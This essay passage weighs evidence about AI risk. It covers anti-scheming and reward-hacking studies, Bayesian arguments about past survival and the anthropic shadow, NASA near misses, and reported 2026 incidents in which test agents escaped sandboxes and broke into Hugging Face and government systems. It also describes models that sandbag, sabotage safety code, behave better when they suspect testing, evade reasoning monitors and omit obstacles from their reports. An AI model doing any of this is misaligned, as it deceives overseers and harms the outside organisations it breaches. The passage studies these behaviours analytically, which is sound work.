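Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a more direct attempt to reduce scheming, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against covert behaviour before acting. They then ran the models through more than 180 situations unlike those used in training and measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking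 a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is good evidence of transfer, because the training worked in situations it hadn't covered. But at the remaining rate of 0.4% per opportunity, a system with a thousand independent opportunities would have a 98% chance of taking at least one covert action. The rate in ordinary use may be much lower, though, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke such behaviour.

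A more serious complication is that the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing their alignment. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested and more when they didn't. Schoen and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests. This is a mild version of the problem with the mock dictator, in systems that had no chance of taking over.

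Barak, a co-author of the study, cited it as evidence that people can observe a tendency to scheme and work on it early. A colleague who also worked on the study replied that as models become more aware of their situation and receive more safety training, the rate of misbehaviour that researchers observe will fall to zero by default. That would look like progress whether or not the underlying problem had gone away. He added that developers tolerate some misbehaviour in a model that is useful enough, so they may not respond even to faults they can see.

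Barak was cautiously optimistic at the time, partly because Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described it as its most capable and most aligned model. Anthropic also reported in the model's system card, the document that describes its safety tests, that Sonnet 4.5 often recognised those tests and tended to behave unusually well when it did. The model may have been better aligned than earlier ones, but its test results alone couldn't show by how much.

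An Anthropic experiment tested transfer between a different pair of settings, conversation and more independent work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways they hadn't trained, reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with fictional malicious users. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

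The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat-style prompts. It behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on tasks it carried out by itself with software tools. The safeguard had failed to transfer between two everyday uses of one model, a much smaller change than the one from Before to After. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also worked. It still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour.

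Both sides can find support in this experiment. A small fault spread in a direction few people would have predicted, and the obvious remedy hid it where developers were most likely to look. But the fault appeared in a system too weak to do serious harm, and researchers found its cause and several remedies within one project, which is how Barak and Marks expect research on weaker systems to help. The model was bad at hiding its intentions, though, so the experiment tells us little about whether researchers would have found the same problem in a model that hid them well.

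### What would change people's minds

Years before these experiments, Yudkowsky told Christiano he was nervous that nobody could test their disagreement before it mattered. Another researcher later predicted that people at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than he would. He offered to bet on this, or to choose experiments with them that might clarify the difference.

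Barak has named some results that would move him towards Yudkowsky and Soares's position. These include AI systems crossing a threshold beyond which they behave completely strategically, and a new approach that could produce any level of intelligence without more computing power. Even on his gradual view, he would worry if deception and collusion increased with ability while alignment methods failed to keep up.

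Barak asked what evidence would count in the other direction, and a commenter who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism named two achievements, either of which would make the optimists' case more plausible. One is getting existing models to almost never fail at things already within their abilities, so that they would never delete a user's whole codebase, for example, or lie in their written reasoning. The other is fully understanding GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Even then, the commenter would probably still oppose building superintelligence. Someone else warned against making a near-zero failure rate the goal, since researchers might then mistake any fall in the rate for progress.

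A clean record should be more reassuring the more likely the tests are to catch a scheming model. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 9% if the tests catch 90% of schemers, but only to 47% if they catch 10%.

Researchers can measure that catch rate by giving a model a hidden goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of four teams found the goal, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. But the model hadn't developed the goal by itself, and it was probably far worse at concealment than the systems that worry Yudkowsky. If teams kept succeeding as models became more capable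 and better at hiding their goals, he would have less reason to dismiss an audit that finds nothing. If teams began to fail while models were still too weak to be dangerous, Barak would have less reason to expect people to notice the problem in advance.

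## What past survival does and does not show

An audit that finds no hidden goal is reassuring only if it would probably have found one had there been one. The same test applies to the much longer record that people who aren't worried about AI often cite, the history of new technologies.

People draw comfort from past survival in three ways. Some say that earlier generations feared trains and printing presses, and that those fears now look silly. Others say that every prediction of the end of the world has failed. And some point out that capable AI is already here and everyone is still alive. An answer to one of these arguments often doesn't answer the others.

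### Trains, printing presses and fire

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the fear of being destroyed by our own inventions is as old as the myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire. He wrote that fire can burn down cities but also became a foundation of civilisation, and that the myth ignores the much greater benefits of most, perhaps all, new technologies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a public debate that year. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that some people thought passengers wouldn't be able to breathe on a train going fifty kilometres an hour. He also mentioned a website that collects foolish warnings from old newspapers.

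The argument that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, and so are probably overestimating those of AI, relies on a biased selection of examples. Someone looking for mistaken warnings will find trains and printing presses but leave out airships, because the people who called them too dangerous for mass transport were right. They will also leave out food additives that turned out to cause cancer and pesticides that turned out to harm people. This is **survivorship bias**, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection. Here the technologies were selected because they turned out to be safe, which is the point in dispute about AI.

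Suppose people have issued a hundred serious warnings about new technologies, and seventy were mistaken. A website that collects foolish warnings will show only those seventy, and its readers may conclude that such warnings are always wrong. The full list would suggest a 30% chance that the next warning is right, before anyone has looked at the details. The bias can also work the other way, since a list of only harmful technologies, such as airships and pesticides, would make any new technology look deadly.

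One reply is that many of the technologies on LeCun's and Andreessen's lists were dangerous at first. Fire destroyed much of Chicago in 1871, and engines of every kind have caught fire. There are far more unsafe ways than safe ways to build almost any technology, and people found the safe ones by trial and error. They were also willing to give up some performance for safety. Even fighter jets carry fire-suppression equipment, despite the added weight.

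A better argument is that people noticed real dangers and dealt with them, which doesn't require the warnings to have been foolish. But this is also the argument for iterative design, and it works for AI only if people survive the failures and notice them in time. All the examples are of recoverable failures, such as the fire in Chicago, after which people rebuilt the city.

The old warnings also differ in content from the warning about AI. Sarah Guo, another investor, told a New York Times conference that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". An AI safety advocate searched for such predictions and found none. The fears were of local harm. Victorian doctors speculated that the motion of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers reasonably demanded that companies bury their overhead wires after a wire electrocuted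 a telegraph lineman in public. The Large Hadron Collider is a closer match, since some people thought it would destroy the Earth. But physicists overwhelmingly rejected that fear, while AI researchers are divided over whether AI poses such a danger.

### Predictions of doom that failed

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, has a more relevant list, which covers predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. He says these predictions first became popular after the First World War. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War did in the seventeenth century.

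People later predicted apocalypses from radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, pollution, metal shortages and global warming. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Landau-Taylor thinks people usually wait twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse and then lose interest, even though no one has refuted the original argument. He regards predictions of an AI apocalypse as the latest in the series.

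A list of past doomsday predictions could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection to the political scientist Ryan Briggs, who had observed that people have long predicted the end of the world at the hands of superior beings and have always been wrong. The post says that doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

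The objection doesn't apply to most of Landau-Taylor's examples. Baldwin and Ehrlich predicted collapse and mass death, which would have left survivors to write about them. If famine had killed a billion people in the 1970s, Ehrlich's book would be famous for being right. The list could therefore have included correct predictions of disasters on that scale, but it has none.

When the date in a prediction of doom passes safely, that also counts against the forecaster, and it counts more if the forecaster was more confident. Suppose a forecaster gives doom a 90% chance by some date and a sceptic gives it 1%. If the date passes safely, the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the forecaster gave it 10%, which favours the sceptic by about ten to one. If the forecaster had given doom only a 10% chance, the chances of a safe outcome would be 99% and 90%, and safety would barely favour the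 sceptic. Even ten independent 10% warnings that all came to nothing would favour the sceptic by less than three to one.

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. The advocate who had looked into trains asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and nobody offered one that qualified. Some critics cited OpenAI's decision to delay releasing its model GPT-2 in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse. Others named Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but he said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to twenty years, so nobody can call that prediction wrong until 2043.

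The search was small, and most people who saw it probably shared the advocate's views, but it did turn up some mistakes. In 2023, for example, a policy group proposed strict rules for AI models above a certain size, on the grounds that they might pose an existential risk, although companies had already released models that large. Asking for a precaution isn't the same as predicting a disaster, but a long run of unnecessary precautions would still suggest poor judgement. The advocate also said that if no AI able to disempower humanity appears within ten years, critics could fairly say that the movement had raised false alarms.

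Landau-Taylor makes a different complaint, that the careful writers never say anything that could turn out to be wrong. They describe models and scenarios, and popularisers then drop the qualifications. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, added a note that 2027 had been only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. In each case, Landau-Taylor sees an unjustified step from "this is possible in principle" to "this will happen soon".

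He is right that a prediction without a date can't fail, so its author deserves no credit for the fact that it hasn't failed yet. But the passage of time doesn't count against the prediction either. He also gives no measurement to support his own statement that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation.

Some predictions fail because people act on them. Landau-Taylor notes that wealthy countries required factories to filter and treat their waste throughout the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. He treats these as problems that industry could solve, which is true, but industry did so partly because people complained about smog.

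The Y2K bug arose because many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years fixing it, and almost nothing went wrong, but people still disagree about whether the work was needed. Sceptics say that even countries that made little effort had few problems. Others reply that those countries had fewer computers, or used software that someone else had already fixed. Programmers could test for the bug in advance by setting a computer's clock to the last second of 1999 and seeing what broke, an advantage that AI developers lack.

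Landau-Taylor agrees that technology becomes more destructive over time, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits while remembering how eager audiences are for stories of doom. His list supports little more than that. It is a reason to check an argument for missing steps, but it doesn't show whether any particular argument has them.

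### What ten safe years would show

Someone who has driven the same road to work for thirty years without a crash can reasonably think the road is fairly safe. "We are still here, so the risk is low" is the same kind of argument, and it can be a good one.

Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. On one, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, and on the other, 20%. The chance of surviving ten years is 90% on the first hypothesis and 11% on the second. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of what actually happened, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. After ten years of survival, the probability of the 20% hypothesis is:

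(0.5 × 0.107) / (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.5 × 0.904) ≈ 0.11

| Years survived | Probability that the yearly risk is 20% | Overall risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Ten safe years should therefore reassure this person a good deal, provided that the danger was present throughout. If AI was too weak to kill everyone during those years, survival was certain under both hypotheses. The probability of the 20% hypothesis is then still 50%, and the risk in the first dangerous year is still 10.5%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, survival Before is not direct evidence about the risk After.

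Past survival should partly reassure someone who isn't sure whether the danger has begun. If they start with even odds that it was present for all ten years or hasn't begun, the probability of the 20% hypothesis falls to 37%. But survival is also some evidence that the dangerous period still lies ahead. The probability that the danger has begun falls from 50% to 34%, because survival is what people would see if it hadn't.

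The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. A person aged 100 has survived every year so far, but has roughly a one in three chance of dying in the next. Each year's AI systems are more capable than the last, so their past record may also be a poor guide to future risk.

Past survival is much more useful for ruling out large risks than for distinguishing between small ones. If the two hypotheses had been annual risks of 1% and 0.1%, ten safe years would have lowered the probability of the 1% hypothesis only from 50% to 48%.

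Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records without any failures. After *n* independent trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For a hundred trials the limit is about 3%, because a system with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all without a failure. A system that fails 2% of the time would still do so 13% of the time. Showing from a track record alone that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, the figure that bridge engineers aim for, would take about 300,000 clean trials.

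The rule also applies only to trials in which the failure could have happened. If a company releases a hundred chatbots without a takeover, but none of them could have taken over, it has made no relevant trials and the rule gives no limit.

Past survival is better evidence about natural hazards than about newer ones, because *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for about 200,000 years. By the rule of three, the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is therefore probably below one in 67,000. Some researchers doubt even this argument, because people could only ever have observed their own survival.

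### The anthropic shadow

Some people had worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth or even the universe. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom warned in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* against taking comfort from the planet's long survival. Any observer will find that their own species has survived so far, however frequent such catastrophes are, because otherwise they would not be there to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom called this an observation selection effect.

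The **anthropic shadow** is the set of past catastrophes that would have left no one to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this shadow leads people to underestimate some of the risks they face. Their example is an eruption like that of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which according to one speculative hypothesis left only about a thousand people alive.

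Let *P* be the chance that such an eruption occurs in a given period, say a million years, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity survives if it does. Take *P* as 0.5 and *Q* as 0.1, and imagine a thousand planets like Earth. Five hundred have an eruption, which kills everyone on all but fifty of them. The other five hundred have no eruption. People are then still alive on 550 planets, and only fifty of these, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The general formula for the frequency that survivors see is:

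*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors would estimate from their history. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It rises as catastrophes become deadlier and grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to find its traces. They conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

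Ćirković (2007) had already presented the same model with the same numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. He explained the effect as a difference between past and future. A huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but nobody alive today could discover that one happened yesterday.

The 2010 paper applies the idea mainly to natural hazards. The idea should matter for hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, that people don't understand well, and whose frequency they estimate mostly from traces on Earth. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares all qualify to some extent. Better evidence can reduce the problem. For example, astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, and past impacts on Earth don't affect the count. Ćirković points to dust around the star Tau Ceti, which suggests that any Earth-like planets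 there orbit among about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the solar system contains.

Others have since applied the anthropic shadow much more broadly. The Effective Altruism Forum post, for example, uses it to set aside the whole history of failed doom predictions. If this is legitimate, the fact that we are still here has no value as evidence.

### Why the bias may cancel out

Everyone in the dispute accepts the arithmetic about the thousand planets. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, questions what the people on those planets should believe. He imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People who see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. They might reason that people in their position tend to underestimate the rate, and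 so raise their own estimate.

Crisford shows that this would be a mistake. A blue sky tends to go with an unusually quiet history, but it is also more likely where catastrophes are rare. People who account for the first effect also have to account for the second, and the two cancel out exactly, so they can ignore the colour of the sky and count the catastrophes.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same argument about the supervolcano. To see the cancellation, suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, and they know that any eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to know whether eruptions occur in half of all periods or in one in eleven.

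| What people learn | Chance if eruptions occur in 1 of 2 periods | Chance if they occur in 1 of 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | The low rate, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% | The high rate, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The low rate, by 72 to 1 |

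Someone who ignored survival and treated the eruptions like coin tosses would also favour the low rate by 72 to 1. The anthropic shadow appears only if people use the second row and leave out the first. Thomas calls this omission a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes when interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

The cancellation works because, once we know how many eruptions there were, humanity's survival adds no evidence about how often they happen. If there were three, the chance that humanity survived them all is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, whether eruptions are common or rare.

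This also explains what the figure of 5.5 means. If people knew that eruptions occurred in half of all periods, and that they had survived, they should expect to find eruptions in only about an eleventh of past periods. But if people find eruptions in an eleventh of past periods, and their record is long enough, they should believe the true rate is about an eleventh, not a half.

The conclusion holds even for catastrophes that nobody could survive. A person who sees a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should think it very unlikely to land heads. Thomas applies the same reasoning to a planet that has gone a thousand periods without a fatal eruption. The observed rate of zero is probably slightly too low, but only because no rate can be below zero, which is also true for the coin.

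### What defenders answer

Defenders reply that being alive is different from seeing a blue sky, because someone who sees a blue sky could have seen a green one, but nobody can observe their own extinction. One defender, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post, put this to Crisford with a thought experiment in which an assassin kills everyone whose coin is about to come up heads too often. Anyone who took part and lived would know that their result was biased. Crisford answered that the survivors' results had the same bias in the earlier version of the experiment, which used coloured tiles instead of killings, and that the bias had not been a reason to change the estimate then. The two did not reach agreement.

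Jonas Moss offered a more technical defence in the comments on Crisford's essay, arguing that people should use probabilities that take their own existence for granted, since they can never observe a situation in which they don't exist. Crisford responded with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carries no information, the player has no reason to prefer the same gun for the second round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the gun that almost always fires.

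Moss at first found it obvious that the survivor learns nothing. After this example, he agreed that his approach was incoherent because it took survival for granted when estimating the risk but not when deciding what to do about it. He later withdrew his defence, but said he was still uncomfortable pretending that people could have observed their own non-existence.

Thomas responds to that discomfort by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no danger of extinction. Both study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jill, unlike Jack, could have found that everyone on Earth had died, so nobody thinks her estimate suffers from the anthropic shadow. But their information differs only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Neither fact has any bearing on volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

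Defenders of the anthropic shadow can still suppose that there are a great many inhabited planets. Some would have survivors even if catastrophes were common, so the existence of survivors somewhere would be no surprise. Crisford accepts that the anthropic shadow can return in this case, but only if people reason as though they were picked at random from observers at the same point in their planet's history. If they include observers from earlier or later times, the result resembles the Doomsday Argument, which says that humanity probably doesn't have a long future, since people alive today would otherwise be surprisingly early. Bostrom himself rejects that argument because it depends so heavily on which observers people choose to count. Crisford thinks he should reject the anthropic shadow for the same reason.

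Thomas's argument has a contestable premise too. He assumes that before people look at the record, they should match their expectations to the known chances. If an eruption has a 50% chance of happening, they should give it a probability of 50%. Some philosophers would instead start with someone who doesn't yet know who they are. If one possible world contains ten people and another contains a hundred, then learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller world by ten to one, because the chance of being Jacob is one in ten in that world and one in a hundred in the other. Extinction limits the number of people, so this reasoning makes it look more likely. Thomas expects his choice of starting point to be controversial, but he prefers it because people shouldn't need a theory of how many observers will ever exist to estimate the bias of a coin.

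The critics have the stronger argument. A defender now has to adopt a disputed theory about how people should reason from their own existence, and that theory supports something closer to the Doomsday Argument than to the original claim about biased records. Correcting for the bias can also make little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid it by using the dates at which planets form, since observers would tend to find themselves on older planets if some cosmic disaster regularly wiped out large regions of space. They concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters occur less than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas simply applies the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, during which no such disaster has happened here, and gets 4.5 billion years.

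If Thomas is right, people who predicted doom can't use the anthropic shadow to explain away our survival. Someone who said every year for ten years that the world had a 50% chance of ending that year gave us a one in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten, so our survival is evidence against those predictions. The estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 67,000 chance of killing everyone each year also stands. So does the ten-year calculation about AI, provided, as before, that the danger was present during those years.

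### Who chose the list

Survival is still weak evidence when the cases were chosen because they survived. Thomas describes a researcher, David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. David finds ten centenarians who follow the diet and observes that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing, because he looked only for people who had reached a hundred, and he would have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten followers of the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had lived to a hundred, he would have had excellent evidence.

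The ten centenarians have the same diet and the same healthy hearts in both versions, but in one David chose them before he could see who had lived, and in the other he chose them afterward. Humanity's survival is like the version in which he chose beforehand, since nobody searched through a collection of planets and picked this one because its people were alive. Thomas therefore thinks people can learn from humanity's survival.

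Andreessen and LeCun chose their examples the way David chose his centenarians. They started from technologies now known to be safe and found people who had once feared them. Their argument would fail even if every disaster in history had left plenty of witnesses, as airships and harmful pesticides did. An ordinary remedy would be to collect all the serious warnings about new technologies from, say, the newspapers of 1900 and 1950, record what each one predicted and how confidently, and only then look up what happened.

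## Whether near misses lead to correction

A **near miss** is an event that could have been a disaster but was not. For example, a driver with a clean thirty-year record may once have run a red light when nobody was coming the other way. In the record, that day looks like any other safe day. Anyone who hopes to reduce a risk step by step has to notice near misses and change something because of them.

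### Why lucky escapes feel like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, even though chance had helped avert disaster in the near miss. Only the ratings after a failure were significantly different.

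In later experiments, participants made a risky choice themselves. In one, students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle and received payoffs for their results. Dillon and Tinsley gave all of them data on past failures and gave one group a paragraph about near misses as well. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option because they felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

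Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose engineers find a damaged seal after a safe flight. If they already knew how often seals are damaged, but not whether a damaged seal destroys the craft 5% or 50% of the time, the safe landing favours the lower figure by about two to one. But if they were unsure whether seals are damaged on one flight in a hundred or one in five, finding a damaged seal favours the higher figure by twenty to one. A near miss can therefore be evidence that a fault is more common than people thought, as well as less harmful, and people who see only the safe landing miss the evidence that it is common.

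Whether a near miss leads to correction also depends on how people interpret it. AIHA's *interpreting near misses* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, in which people think their precautions worked, from "vulnerable" ones, in which they think they were lucky. The same event can be seen either way. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate later hazards and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions.

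### How NASA came to accept a recurring fault

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol misread near misses for years. The near misses involved hot gas damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage, but engineers found some in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They analysed it, decided the joint still had a margin of safety, and let the flights continue. Damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and they gradually widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

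Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**. In her account, engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and managers did not knowingly break the rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision looked reasonable given the one before. But every safe landing also became evidence for going ahead with the next launch, although the fault was still there.

The forecast for *Challenger*'s last launch, in January 1986, was just below freezing, and nobody had tested the O-rings for safety below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers would not recommend a launch. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but one of them, Roger Boisjoly, recalls in Vice's *how mistakes were made* that this time they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was unsafe. NASA launched, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

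The disaster led to a temporary correction. NASA (2013) describes a renewed focus on safety in human spaceflight that lasted "a number of years", while cost-cutting shifted to robotic spacecraft. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one.

Research by Peter Madsen, summarised in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that NASA recorded near misses more fully and learned more from them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Staff were reporting few near misses when *Columbia* flew. Tinsley also blames poor leadership for some failures to learn, but thinks more basic psychology plays a part.

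### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports allegations that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The agents were trying to do well on the test, though accounts differ on how the attack was meant to help. Hugging Face's investigators believe they were looking for solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked.

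Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (Centrum.cz, 2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI itself had not detected the attack. It adds that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. On 30 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also reached four other services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

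OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Inc. Russia (2026) adds that OpenAI set up a round-the-clock response system and new ways to stop dangerous tasks.

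There had been earlier warnings. California alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported in late September that Australia was conducting a forensic investigation and that an agent had written files to an internal government server. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, California alleges that the agents accessed foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

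OpenAI also reviewed how its agents had behaved on American government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents went beyond their instructions at the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but apparently obtained only public information. The company disclosed the review on 25 September and warned the agencies involved.

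Other developers had similar failures. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which agents left a test environment and reached outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and badly configured tests going back to April. Anthropic later said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that in October, agents tried to get into restricted parts of the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. It cites Trajectory Labs, an outside research company, as saying that the agents were running Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

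On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent in a training run escaped again and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes but did not stop the run, which continued for two hours until staff intervened. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

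| Incident | How long people took to find out | What the developer stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government sites, June | About three months until press reports of the investigation | Nothing before the July attack | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, July | Three days until disclosure; a week until OpenAI traced its agents | Some training for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Another escape in September |
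| Anthropic's tests, from April | At least three months for the earliest | Outside cyber tests and some training, for several weeks | Disclosure of a fourth incident in September |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Minutes for OpenAI; less than a week for the public | Training of the most capable models, for 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |

Reuters reported Anthropic's fourth incident but did not show that it happened after the pause, so it may not be a recurrence. OpenAI's September escape was clearly a recurrence, although it did far less damage than the July attack.

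In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

### Correction or patching

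These events fit part of Barak's prediction that people would see failures growing in size long before one could kill everyone. In the 2025 experiments, models cheated on coding tests without harming anyone. A year later, agents trying to do well on a test broke into another company, a failure people could still recover from. The companies halted valuable work while competing hard for customers, and OpenAI withdrew a model it could have sold.

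OpenAI also tried to find failures before they happened by having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups examine its models, code and monitoring. But Inc. Russia notes that one of them, Apollo Research, is allowed to study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

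The other reading is that the companies are patching each weakness so that development can continue, and will keep doing so until a failure is unrecoverable. The July attack led to new defences, but an agent got past them within weeks. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

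Most of the reported repairs contain agents or help people catch them, but don't make them less inclined to escape. Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra show little sign of progress on reducing that inclination. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some of them was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve.

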